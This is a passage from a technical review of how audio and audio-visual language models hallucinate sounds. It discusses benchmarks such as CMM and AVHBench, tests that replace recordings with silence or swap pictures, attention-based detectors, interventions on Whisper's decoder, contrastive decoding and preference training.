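Still, their conclusion that the gains from listening are marginal is too strong. They traced 122 MMAU questions whose answers this training had corrected, and 69 of the corrections disappeared when silence replaced the recording (own calculation). The recording therefore seemed to matter for more than half of these questions, although usually only for choosing among listed options.

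One remedy is to throw out questions that models can guess. In *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 3,000 questions for an audio research competition. They dropped a question if more than one model answered it correctly when silence replaced the recording, if the right option was the most probable text, or if a text model could answer it. People then checked the remaining questions. The best of 36 entries scored 58.3%, compared with 25.5% for random guessing.

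Mizar's results suggest that this filter works. When the recordings were replaced with silence, Mizar kept about 24% of its above-chance score on the competition's development questions, which went through the same filter, compared with about 70% on MMAU (own calculations).

### A guessable question or a fabricated answer

If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly without the recording, the question is guessable. The answer isn't evidence that the model claimed to hear anything, because the model was told to pick an option and a sensible person would guess too. But if the model confidently describes a recording that is no longer there, it is fabricating, even if the description happens to match the original.

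MMAU-Pro's noise test, the Mizar comparison and *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* measure guessing. *When Silence Matters* uses problems that need no audio, so it measures how much audio disturbs a model's answers. The noise clips used by Zhao and colleagues and the previous section's tests of transcripts and speaker counts come closer to measuring fabrication. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) muted videos and found that five of six models reported matching sound for more than 80% of them, though the models could still see the pictures.

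When the recording is replaced, accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that correctly denies hearing a sound from one that hallucinates it, because answers are still scored against the original recording. Plachouras and colleagues asked whether a bird was present in clips, half of which contained one. When they replaced the recordings with noise, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 90% to exactly 50%. A model would score 50% whether it correctly denied hearing a bird in every noise clip or reported one every time.

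Open-ended answers give a better hint of whether models respond as if they had a recording that is missing. On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, the eight models in the study by Foo and colleagues averaged 66.0% with the recordings and 67.9% without them. Replies that said the audio was missing should have received low marks, so the models probably answered most of these questions as if they had the recording, though someone would have to read the replies to be sure.

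*MIRAGE* (2026) measures this behaviour directly for images by asking models about pictures that nobody supplied. A language model checks whether each reply mentions the missing picture or expresses uncertainty, and the "mirage rate" is the share of replies that do neither. An audio version could count "I hear nothing" as correct for silence, "only noise" for noise, and "there is no recording" when the tester attaches none.

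Such scoring could reverse some results. Plachouras and colleagues gave three text models multiple-choice questions about acoustic properties without saying that the audio was missing, and only 1.3–5.8% of the replies were valid answers. They counted replies that the audio was missing as invalid, so the models got almost no credit. If most of the invalid replies were of this kind, the same models would score above 90% on a test of fabrication. When told that the audio was unavailable and that they must guess, the models gave valid answers 99.5% of the time.

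AQUA-Bench, Kuan and Lee's test of unanswerable questions, counts an unanswerable question only if the model solved the answerable version, which keeps uninformative models from doing well. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 96.4% of animal sounds, but when Kuan and Lee removed the right option, it chose "none of the above" for only 20.5% of the sounds it had identified. A replacement test could likewise count "I hear nothing" only where the model had answered correctly with the real recording. It would also have to keep the prompt fixed, since every model in AQUA-Bench improved when told it could reject all the options.

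## Sounds that models infer from the picture

Some audio language models also take video. In one clip, a person talks through a woodworking project with a hammer in view, and the soundtrack contains only the voice and some birdsong. A model may still report hammering. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) calls this visual dominance: the model uses the picture to answer a question about sound.

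In the other designs, the misleading expectation comes mostly from the question or the language prior, and a tester can't remove the question and still get an answer. With a picture, the tester can blur it, swap it or leave it out without changing the recording or the question.

### Present and absent sounds in CMM

Leng and colleagues' benchmark, CMM, has 1,200 clips with two yes-or-no questions each, one about something present and one about something absent. The clips fall into six groups of 200:

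- **Visual dominance:** a visible object suggests an absent sound, as the hammer does.
- **Audio dominance:** a sound suggests an absent sight, such as lightning during audible thunder.
- **Language dominance:** the video shows something odd, such as shoes worn on fingers, and the question asks about the ordinary version.
- **Visual-language:** the question asks about a sight that is common in video captions, such as a phone when a person is in view.
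- **Audio-language:** the question asks about a sound that is common in audio captions, such as barking when a dog only whimpers.
- **Visual-audio-language:** the question relies on a common pairing of sight and sound, such as trees and birdsong.

Only the questions in the visual-dominance and audio-language groups and half of those in the last group are about sounds. They make up 1,000 of the 2,400 questions (own calculation), so an overall CMM score is a poor measure of hallucinated sounds.

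To test for visual dominance, Leng and colleagues used AudioCaps clips. One program listed the objects in the frames, and another extracted the sound sources from the caption. The team kept clips in which a visible object matched none of those sources, and checked them by hand. They report the share of present sounds that a model accepts and the share of absent sounds that it rejects. These two rates are enough to calculate d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier. The results date from 2024 and are mainly of historical interest.

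| Model | Present sounds accepted, % | Absent sounds rejected, % | d′ (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5 | 34.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.0 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| FAVOR | 89.0 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reka Core | 35.6 | 69.4 | 0.1 |

The two Gemini models accepted about two thirds of the absent sounds. Sounds misled them much less about which objects were visible. In the audio-dominance group, Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 86.5% of the absent objects. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contain more pictures than sound. That may be right, but it may also be easier to tell from a picture whether an object is visible than to tell from a soundtrack whether it makes a noise.

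### Blurring the picture, or leaving it out

A model that says yes to most questions would also do badly on visual dominance, so a low score doesn't prove that the picture caused the errors. Leng and colleagues therefore blurred an example video step by step. As the blur increased, VideoLLaMA2 became less likely to give the false "yes" and more likely to answer "no". With the video of shoes on fingers, where the picture contradicted the false claim, blurring made "yes" more likely, so blur evidently doesn't just push the model towards "no". However, this test used one model and one video for each kind of error.

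*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. It has 2,136 videos, including 1,106 real ones and 1,030 with a soundtrack from another video. One task asks "Is the [object] making sound in the audio?" about an object that is always visible. The object makes a sound in 1,145 questions and is silent in another 1,145.

GPT-4 sorted the objects into sounding and silent ones, using captions and an image-tagging program. People then checked the answers and corrected about 20% of them. Kim and colleagues also planted errors in about 10% of the answers given to one annotator, who apparently caught nearly all of the errors.

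They ran the task with the picture and audio together, then with the audio alone. All nine models compared this way were more accurate without the picture. The table shows four of them. We calculated the shares of silent objects accepted from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| Model | Accuracy, both inputs | Accuracy, audio alone | Sounding objects accepted, both | Sounding objects accepted, audio alone | Silent objects accepted, both | Silent objects accepted, audio alone |
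|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2 | 74.2 | 79.8 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Video-SALMONN | 65.2 | 66.5 | 76.9 | 56.8 | 46.5 | 23.8 |
| Gemini Flash | 63.0 | 65.2 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| PandaGPT | 61.3 | 64.1 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 | 53.4 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show most of the picture's effect. Removing the picture raised Video-SALMONN's accuracy by only 1.3 points but halved its false "yes" answers. The model also missed many more real sounds, so its sensitivity (d′) stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. The picture had mostly lowered the model's threshold for saying yes. Gemini Flash, by contrast, accepted 64% of the silent objects even without the picture. Most of its errors would therefore have occurred anyway, but anyone who tested it only with both audio and video would have wrongly attributed them to the video.

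The recording and the question stay the same, so removing the picture must cause the change in the answers. Some of the extra "yes" answers given with the picture may still be reasonable, since a video of someone strumming a guitar is fair evidence that the guitar is making a sound. Removing the picture also changes the form of the input, which could affect a model trained mostly on complete videos.

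### Newer models

*Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (Mi, Pan et al., October 2026) reported scores for two newer models. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 69.3% on CMM's visual-dominance questions and 67.6% on AVHBench's sound questions, while MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 78.3% and 72.8%. On AVHBench, both scored below the 74.2% that Video-LLaMA2 got two years earlier.

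These scores depend heavily on the set-up, though. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, list AVHBench accuracies from five other papers for Qwen2.5-Omni before any correction, ranging from 66.7% to 77.4%. On CMM, *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 56.5% of the absent sounds in the visual-dominance group, while Mi and colleagues' scores imply about 43% (own calculation). Both figures are better than those of the 2024 Gemini models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

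In *OmniConfess*, Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models on a selection of hard CMM questions. Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 score of 70.1%, Qwen3-Omni 74.6% and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 76.4%. The order suggests some progress, but these scores aren't comparable with those on the full benchmark.

Mi and colleagues also retested the questions their models got wrong without the misleading input, which was the picture for questions about sound and the soundtrack for questions about sights. This corrected 53–74% of the errors on CMM and 32–46% on AVHBench. They conclude that the relevant evidence often remains recoverable. However, any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it, so one also needs to know how many right answers withholding the same input would make wrong.

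They also compared answers to AVHBench's sound questions with and without the picture. Where the two answers differed, the one from audio alone was right in 54.2% of cases for Qwen2.5-Omni and 48.6% for MiniCPM-o. Removing the picture therefore corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, which is what a shifted threshold would produce.

### Swapping pictures and soundtracks

Ma and Lin avoid the problem of a missing input by exchanging pictures between clips. They take a question such as "Is there a cello sound?" and two clips for which the right answers differ. Combining each picture with each soundtrack gives four versions. For each version they measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The image effect is the average change in that preference when only the picture changes, and the audio effect is the change when only the soundtrack does. The picture's share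 of the total is

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |audio effect|)

The index should be 0 for a question about sound. On clips of musical performances, it averaged 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o, so the picture influenced the answers about as much as the sound did. When Ma and Lin had a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni write out its answers, it followed the soundtrack in only 43% of cases where the picture and sound disagreed.

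On clips of everyday sounds, the index for Qwen2.5-Omni was lower, at 0.29, because the soundtrack had a larger effect and the picture a smaller one. A model may rely more on the picture when sounds are hard to tell apart, as those of some instruments are, though Ma and Lin did not test this directly.

Wen and colleagues took videos of falls, crashes and breakages, which viewers expect to be loud, and either muted them or replaced their sound with that of another video. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the sound was missing in 13.4% of the muted clips, and Qwen3-Omni in none. When the sound came from another video, Gemini noticed the mismatch 18.3% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 37.3%. On the original clips, Gemini was correct 100% of the time when asked about missing sound and 93.6% when asked about mismatches, so a test with only ordinary videos would be misleading.

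*When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller test. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes to 91.8% of the questions about muted videos, although the percentages suggest there were only 73 questions (own calculation).

Muting alone doesn't show that the picture caused these errors, because models also invent speakers when given silence without a picture. Testing the same silent track with a black screen would help separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the silence.

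### First-person video

Videos from head-mounted cameras are a useful test because the camera shakes and hands block the view, so the sound often carries information that the picture lacks. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about 300 such clips. They distinguish foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions make, from background sounds such as wind or music. This work is separate from the attack suite by Seth, Kumar and colleagues.

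Qwen2.5-Omni did best of the four models tested. It correctly answered 56.2% of questions about real foreground sounds, but only 27.3% of those about absent ones. For background sounds, the figures were 63.4% and 39.5%. VideoLLaMA2 described the sound of digging in one clip with digging tools, and its description was nearly the same with and without the soundtrack. The same researchers also found a strong bias towards the picture in *EgoAVU* (2026), a related benchmark.

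The low scores for absent sounds may have causes besides the picture, including the wording of the questions. About half of the questions ask where a sound comes from, such as "Where is the hissing sound coming from?", which implies that the sound is there. VideoLLaMA2 named a handbag when asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, and the wording may have misled it as much as the picture did.

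The labels are also weaker than those in AVHBench. Qwen2.5-Omni itself captioned the soundtracks, and a text model then proposed plausible sounds that were supposedly absent. People removed redundant and badly formed questions, but the published description doesn't mention anyone listening for the proposed sounds, so some of them may be present.

Seth, Mei and colleagues suggest that models do worse on foreground sounds because they rely on visual cues. This explanation fits the results for absent sounds, since a visible action can suggest a noise. It fits the results for real sounds less well, because the picture should help the model answer those questions. Those questions may simply be harder, because they ask the model to name the action that made the noise, whereas a question about a background sound may only ask whether it is present.

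### Models that only hear

CMM's audio-language group has no pictures, so it can also test models that don't accept video. Many of its absent sounds resemble the adversarial negatives described earlier. In 2024, Qwen2-Audio rejected 34.5% of them, Audio Flamingo 39%, GAMA-IT 52% and SALMONN 59%. All four accepted at least 89% of the sounds that were present. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected only 14.5% of the absent sounds, fewer than in the visual-dominance group, so it reports absent sounds even without a picture. *Don't Let the Video Speak* reports that the newer Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 78%. Some of these errors are closer to mislabelling than to invention, since a model that reports barking when a dog whimpers has correctly identified the dog.

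Leng and colleagues also asked whether models invent things that often go together in captions. For two items, their co-occurrence score is

captions that mention both / (captions that mention the first + captions that mention the second)

If 1,000 captions mention trees, 500 mention birdsong and 150 mention both, the score is 150/(1,000 + 500), or 0.1. A pair's score can be at most 0.5. A clip with several pairs gets the sum of their scores.

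They calculated this score for 200 absent items in each of the three association groups and tested FAVOR, GroundingGPT and VideoLLaMA2. The scores tended to be higher where the models hallucinated. This supports the idea that models learn such pairings in training, but it is only a correlation. Label errors, which are more likely for plausible items, could explain part of it.

Experiments with pictures can't measure how often audio-only models infer absent sounds from other sounds. A model can resist a misleading picture and still report a car horn because it detects traffic, so the size of one effect can't be used to estimate the other. In AVHBench, the audio-only model LTU reported hearing about 51% of the silent objects, although it received no picture (own calculation).

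The equivalent test for such a model would remove the traffic from the recording and check whether the model still reports the horn. This is hard with an ordinary recording because the sounds overlap. It is much easier if the tester mixes the clip from separate recordings, as Kuan and Lee did with barks and coughs, and makes one version with the traffic and one without.

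## What internal signals and interventions show about the cause

When a model reports a bark that isn't in the recording, the encoder may have lost the detail needed to rule a bark out (weak encoding), or kept it while the language model gave it too little weight (neglect). The model may also have learned to accept whatever a question assumes, or to write something whenever asked. Answer scores alone do little to separate these causes, so researchers have also measured what happens inside models and altered parts of them.

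### How much attention the recording gets

Before a language model picks its next token, each of its attention heads assigns a weight to every earlier position: the audio vectors, the words of the question and the answer so far. The weights sum to 1. The head then passes on a weighted sum of the vectors it reads at those positions:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Seth and colleagues found that models in their attack suite gave the audio less attention when a question presupposed a sound that wasn't in the recording. This is consistent with models neglecting the audio, but the lower share of attention could also result from the error. Once a model starts to describe absent seagulls, for example, it also attends to its own words, which necessarily reduces the share left for the recording.

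A large share of attention on the audio doesn't prove that the model used the recording, because a position's effect also depends on its vector. Suppose a head gives an audio position a weight of 0.6, and that position's vector would add 0.1 to the score for "yes" at full weight. A text position has a weight of only 0.1, but its vector would add 2. The audio then contributes 0.06 and the text 0.2. Lower layers also move information between positions, so a word in the answer may already carry information from the recording. Testing whether the model used the information a head retrieves requires changing that information and checking whether the answer changes.

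*From Attention to Semantics*, published in November 2026, shows that attention to the audio can be high even when the sound is invented. The researchers had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 AudioCaps clips and compared its attention for real and invented sounds in layers 15 to 22, where attention to the audio peaks. Average attention was similar for both, but it was focused on different parts of the audio. In one clip, the model's attention was on one part of the recording when it wrote that water flows and on another when it wrote that a goat baas, although there was no goat.

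This result doesn't contradict Seth and colleagues, who compared types of question, whereas this study compared sounds within plain descriptions. This study also averaged over all heads, which could hide a difference in only a few of them.

### Reading the sounds that a model attended to

The same researchers built a detector that checks whether the audio the model attends to supports the sound in its answer. For each sound, the detector takes the three audio positions with the most attention in each chosen layer, 24 in all for Audio Flamingo 3. It compares the model's internal vector at each position with vectors that the same language model produces from written captions. If one of the closest captions mentions a matching sound, the position counts as a vote for that sound. On one of the two test sets, the detector flags a sound as invented if it gets fewer than five of the 24 votes.

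The method picks up information about the recording. In a separate test with Audio Flamingo 3, 64% of positions led to a caption that matched the clip's label, compared with 3% when the researchers used silence. But about a third of positions led to no match, so a lack of votes can mean either that the lookup failed or that the audio lacked evidence.

The tests of the detector used AudioSet Strong, which has detailed sound labels, and DCASE2019, a set of synthetic household recordings, with 500 clips for each model and dataset. The baselines used the model's uncertainty about its output words, its attention, or random guesses. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting invented sounds.

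| Model | AudioSet Strong, detector | AudioSet Strong, best baseline | DCASE2019, detector | DCASE2019, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 33.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 54.3 | 45.8 | 53.7 | 47.5 |

These scores are probably too high, because the researchers selected the test clips after seeing the outcomes. They say so in the appendix, but the main text describes the clips as a sample. Some of the differences also amount to only a few sounds. The DCASE2019 percentages for Audio Flamingo 3 imply only 19 invented sounds, of which the detector found nine and the best baseline seven (own calculation).

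The researchers also silenced the ten positions with the most attention for the goat and asked again. The goat disappeared from the description, but so did the water. They then spared the positions that supported other sounds. On AudioSet Strong, this lowered the share of invented sounds from 22.7% to 14.9% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.5% to 21.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and both models mentioned slightly more of the real sounds. Step-Audio 2 mini barely improved, from 19.7% to 19.4%, and mentioned fewer real sounds.

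Some hallucinations seem to depend on a particular stretch of sound that the model misinterprets, because silencing short stretches should have made little difference if the models had simply ignored the recording. This evidence is limited, since even irrelevant silence can change a model's answers, as the previous tests with replaced recordings showed. The rates also depend heavily on how specific a label has to be. Other matching rules raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 14.9% to as much as 36.0% for the same answers.

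### Attention when speech models invent words

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) studied transcription and translation by Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. In a correct transcript from Voxtral, the attention of one head moved steadily through the recording as the model wrote, but in an invented transcript it fell back to the opening of the recording and stayed there. Because the attention stayed on the audio instead of shifting to the text, a measure of total attention to the audio would have missed the problem.

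Simple classifiers used four measurements from each attention head: the balance of attention between the audio and the text already written, how much the attention pattern changed from one token to the next, how widely the head spread its attention over the audio, and how widely it spread its attention over the text. The classifiers were trained on 40,000 recordings from the European Parliament and tested on 7,080 more, along with 3,916 utterances from noisy phone calls and 4,613 translation examples.

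The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks hallucinations above correct outputs. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of outputs labelled as hallucinations. That share was about 3% in the parliament data, 16–21% in the phone call data and 5% in the translation data.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio, attention | Qwen2-Audio, best baseline | Voxtral-3B, attention | Voxtral-3B, best baseline |
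|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Phone calls | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Translation, after training on translation | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Translation, after training on transcription | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

On phone calls, the Qwen2-Audio classifiers with the most features flagged 67–79% of outputs, although only 20.6% were labelled as hallucinations. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this to a badly set threshold, since the PR-AUC is about the same as on parliamentary speech. But hallucinations were roughly six times as common in the phone calls, which makes a given PR-AUC easier to reach, so the classifiers must also have been worse at distinguishing hallucinations from other outputs.

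The labels came from a formula that combines word errors with changes in meaning. Among outputs that people had also checked, 98% of those the formula flagged were hallucinations, but it flagged only 44% of all hallucinations. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise mainly severe cases.

The detectors' poor transfer from transcription to translation is the result most relevant to cause. If hallucination had one signature in attention, a detector for one task should work at least moderately well on the other. For each of the four measurements, the 50 most useful attention heads for the two tasks overlapped by only 8–32%. Some heads may be interchangeable, in which case the overlap understates the similarity, but the detectors still seem to have learned the signs of a failed transcript more than the cause of hallucination.

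### Altering Whisper's decoder

Interventions on Whisper give more direct evidence, because the correct transcript of non-speech audio is empty. *Calm-Whisper* tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise, and the model wrote text for 99.97% of them. More than half of the outputs were just "so". A recogniser without a word-by-word decoder wrote text for 13.5% of the clips. This suggests that the decoder is the cause, although the two models were also trained on different data.

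Each layer of the decoder has 20 self-attention heads. The team switched off one numbered head at a time, apparently in every layer at once. Switching off head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30 percentage points. The unaltered model already hallucinated on all but about three clips (own calculation), so the rate could hardly rise. The team's conclusion that 12 of the heads protect against hallucination therefore rests on very small increases in the rate when those heads were switched off.

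Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the hallucination rate to 24.1%. The team attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to these three heads, but the heads' effects aren't additive, so the hallucinations can't be divided up this way. Switching off heads 1 and 11 left a higher rate than switching off head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the group of three raised the rate again. There is also no particular reason to expect heads with the same number in different layers to do the same job.

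Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered the decoder's internal vectors instead, with a method they call Hallucination Space Projection. They collected vectors from non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text and from others for which it wrote nothing, and subtracted one group from the other in pairs. From these differences they extracted a few main directions, four in the case of large-v3. While Whisper runs, the method removes the part of each vector h that lies along those directions, the rows of a matrix B:

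new h = h − α(hBᵀ)B

α sets the strength of the removal, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The change raises the probability Whisper assigns to "no speech", so its built-in check discards more text. A gated version makes the change only if Whisper already gives "no speech" a probability of at least 5%.

The next table compares both approaches by hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K and word error rate on clean English audiobooks, both in percent. The two studies' baseline rates differ, probably because only the second used Whisper's no-speech check.

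| Version of large-v3 | Text on city noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, *Calm-Whisper* test | 99.97 | 2.12 |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10 | 3.57 |
| Three heads retrained on non-speech audio | 15.51 | 2.19 |
| Whole decoder retrained on non-speech audio | 0.01 | 100 |
| Unaltered, projection test | 76.08 | 4.06 |
| Projection on every clip | 0.87 | 12.95 |
| Gated projection | 2.74 | 6.17 |

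Retraining the whole decoder apparently made the model output nothing, since its word error rate was 100%, the same as for an empty transcript. Retraining only the three heads did far less damage. Applying projection to every clip made large-v3 reject 10.5% of the clean audiobook recordings as non-speech, compared with 2.9% with gated projection and almost none without projection.

In signal detection terms, text kept for real speech is a hit and text written for non-speech is a false alarm. The measure d′ shows how well the model separates the two kinds of audio. For the medium-sized Whisper, the published averages give a d′ of about 3.5 without the projection, whether the no-speech check discards text at a probability of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and about 3.1 with the projection at every threshold tested (own calculations, which are rough because some rates are close to 100%). The projection therefore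 made the model less likely to write text, without making it better at telling speech from noise.

Both studies support the view that the cause is a learned tendency to output text. Whisper's decoder has much of the information needed to tell whether anyone is speaking, but its normal settings favour producing words. Neither study shows that the altered models still transcribe a quiet "thank you", because both tested speech transcription on audiobooks, where Whisper's usual stock phrases are rare.

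### What happens when the encoder fails

The opposite experiment is to damage the encoder and see whether fluent inventions appear. Sayed, Singh and colleagues did this in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), using two speech recognisers from NVIDIA. One turns the encoder's output directly into pieces of words. The other also has a small network that tracks the text produced so far. Their encoders process the audio through 18 and 17 blocks in sequence, and the researchers bypassed one block at a time by passing its input straight to the next stage.

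Bypassing a middle block had little effect, but bypassing the last one made almost every transcript from the simpler model and most of those from the other divergent. A transcript counted as divergent mainly when it shared no four-word sequence with the correct one. The share of divergent transcripts rose by 94 to 99 percentage points for the simpler model and by 42 to 88 for the other, depending on the recording conditions.

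A language model then judged 354 outputs from altered models and found no fluent invention. Only 120 of these outputs came from bypassing the last block, and zero cases in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% (own calculation). The rest came from a control that bypassed a middle block and from changes to the small text-tracking network. With the last block bypassed, the simpler model mostly produced garbled fragments that sounded a little like the original words, and the other model repeated itself.

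Sayed and colleagues call the loss of usable acoustic information a precondition for hallucination, not its full cause. The result suggests that bad encoding alone doesn't produce a fluent false sentence, because something else has to supply the fluency. But these recognisers have little or no internal language model, so they were unlikely to invent fluent sentences anyway. Repeating the experiment on Whisper or an audio language model would be more informative.

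Bypassing a whole block also disrupts a model much more than ordinary noise does. Given a noisy sentence about birds that "look like a dinosaur", an unaltered model produced one about things that "look like a diamond sword". The phrases sound similar and the output is fluent, as one would expect if the model relied partly on its language prior to choose words when the audio was slightly degraded.

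Results from the unaltered models also show why error measures need checking. The divergence rule flagged 301 of their transcripts, but the judge found fluent invented text in only nine. Most of the others were short sentences with an ordinary mistake.

### Subtracting the answer without the recording

Audio-Aware Decoding, the contrastive decoding method that Hsu and colleagues introduced, changes the balance between the recording and the prior while leaving the model itself alone. At each step, the model calculates a score for every possible token, once with the recording and once without it. The method combines them:

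z = γ·z(audio) − δ·z(no audio)

The model then turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. A common setting is γ = 2 and δ = 1. Suppose somebody asks whether a dog is barking, and the model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Scores | Yes | No | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Without the recording | 3.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Combined | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 18% |

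Without the recording, "yes" leads by 2.5, and with it by only 0.5, so the recording contributed 2.0 against "yes". The combined lead is 2.5 − 2 × 2.0 = −1.5, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". With this setting, the method therefore keeps the prior at full strength and counts the evidence from the recording twice. Neutralising the bias towards "yes" would take equal values of γ and δ, although Hsu and colleagues describe the method as doing so.

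The original version uses a silent clip instead of removing the audio, which works only if the model tends to answer "yes" to silence. A better model would answer "no", and the method can then turn a correct "no" into a hallucinated "yes". For example, if "no" leads by 3 for the silent clip and by 1 for the real one, the combined scores put "yes" ahead by 1.

The original study reports that F1 for "no" rose by between 0.046 and 0.428 across three models and three kinds of absent sound. These gains are measured against the plain question and combine the weaker of two main decoding settings (γ = 1.5, δ = 0.5) with an added instruction to focus on the audio. The instruction alone accounted for 0.331 of the largest gain, 0.428 for SALMONN-7B with random sounds. For Qwen2-Audio, the instruction accounted for 0.095 of a 0.328 gain, so most of that improvement came from the decoding.

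The method didn't make models more accurate with adversarial negatives. Doubling the evidence can't help if the evidence is poor, so these errors may involve weak encoding, though wrong labels would also keep accuracy from rising. On Clotho-AQA, where people wrote the yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.3 points, which suggests that the models had useful evidence there but gave it too little weight.

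### The same method on open questions

Soi and colleagues tested Audio-Aware Decoding on eight open models with MISHAP-Bench's misleading questions. The method lowered the hallucination rate in 49 of 56 combinations of model and question strategy, including all eight models for absent premises. The table gives the rates before and after, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Absent premise | All context questions | All knowledge questions | Overall |
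|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6 → 38.4 | 48.2 → 48.0 | 23.9 → 23.9 | 36.1 → 35.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.7 → 42.0 | 57.7 → 41.2 | 43.3 → 24.4 | 50.5 → 32.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.8 → 48.7 | 65.2 → 48.5 | 63.2 → 49.4 | 64.2 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 70.1 → 48.4 | 68.2 → 55.0 | 59.0 → 53.7 | 63.6 → 54.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 90.9 → 71.9 | 78.5 → 63.5 | 71.1 → 48.5 | 74.8 → 56.0 |

Qwen2.5-Omni's overall rate hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. On context questions, its rate fell from 37.2% to 25.2% for speech but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% for environmental sound. Giving the recording more weight makes answers worse if the model has misinterpreted it, so the rise would be consistent with this model encoding environmental sounds weakly.

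The improvement on knowledge questions is odd, because a listener can't tell from a recording which microphone somebody used or whether the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" exists, so better use of the audio shouldn't help much. Yet Kimi-Audio's rate fell by 44% on knowledge questions and by only 29% on context questions (own calculation). The method may have made some models more cautious in general, perhaps by making them decline to answer more often, which the judge accepts. Here too, the method came with an added instruction to focus on the audio.

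Three other methods subtract different scores. One compares the recording with a noisy copy of itself. It lowered the rate for absent premises in seven models, but usually by less than leaving out the audio did. For Audio Flamingo 3, the rate fell to 68.1% with the noisy copy and to 48.7% with the audio left out. Another method adds the instruction "Ignore Audio" whenever the model is uncertain about the next token, and it raised the rate for absent premises in every model. The third compares the model's final scores with those from an earlier layer, and it increased context hallucinations about speech in every model. The benefit evidently depends on what a method subtracts, and leaving out the audio worked best here.

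### Training models to reject absent sounds

Unlike decoding methods, training changes the model itself, so it can show whether a behavior is easy to change. In Kuan and Lee's LISTEN experiment, described earlier, adding examples about absent sounds to the training data made a model more accurate. Assuming half of the test questions concerned present sounds, the model accepted about 91% of these both before and after the change, while its yes rate for absent sounds fell from about 59% to 36% (own calculations). This means it became better at distinguishing present sounds from absent ones.

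Kuan and Lee trained only the adapter, so the encoder must already have preserved the information that the better model used. This is strong evidence that weak encoding didn't cause those errors. It doesn't show whether the adapter failed to pass the information on or the language model failed to use it.

Chen and colleagues' AHA alignment method uses preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one more likely. The worse answers are plausible but false for the recording, so fluency alone doesn't distinguish them from the better ones. The method targets the cause that Chen and colleagues propose, which is training that rewards plausible wording over fidelity to the recording. A gain would be compatible with both neglect and habit, because the model could improve either by giving the recording more weight or by becoming more sceptical.

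Seth and colleagues also used preference training, on their own dataset, AHA-Guard. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of accepting random sounds in presupposing questions fell from 68.74% to 39.01%, but its rate of accepting plausible absent sounds in direct questions rose from 28.32% to 33.16%. Both rates should have fallen if the model had become better at detecting absent sounds. It seems instead to have learned how to respond to one kind of question, which supports the view that its errors on presupposing questions come mainly from a habit of accepting premises. The increase on direct questions is small enough that chance or label errors could explain it, but it isn't an improvement.

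In their tests, prompting the model to reason step by step worsened its answers to questions that presuppose a sound. A model that starts to reason about how far away the seagulls are writes more text about seagulls, and each sentence makes the next one more likely. Kuan and Lee's MATCH also adds text before the answer, but the model describes the recording before it receives the question. That helped, so the benefit of extra text probably depends on whether the model writes it before or after receiving the false premise.

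### Separating neglect from habit

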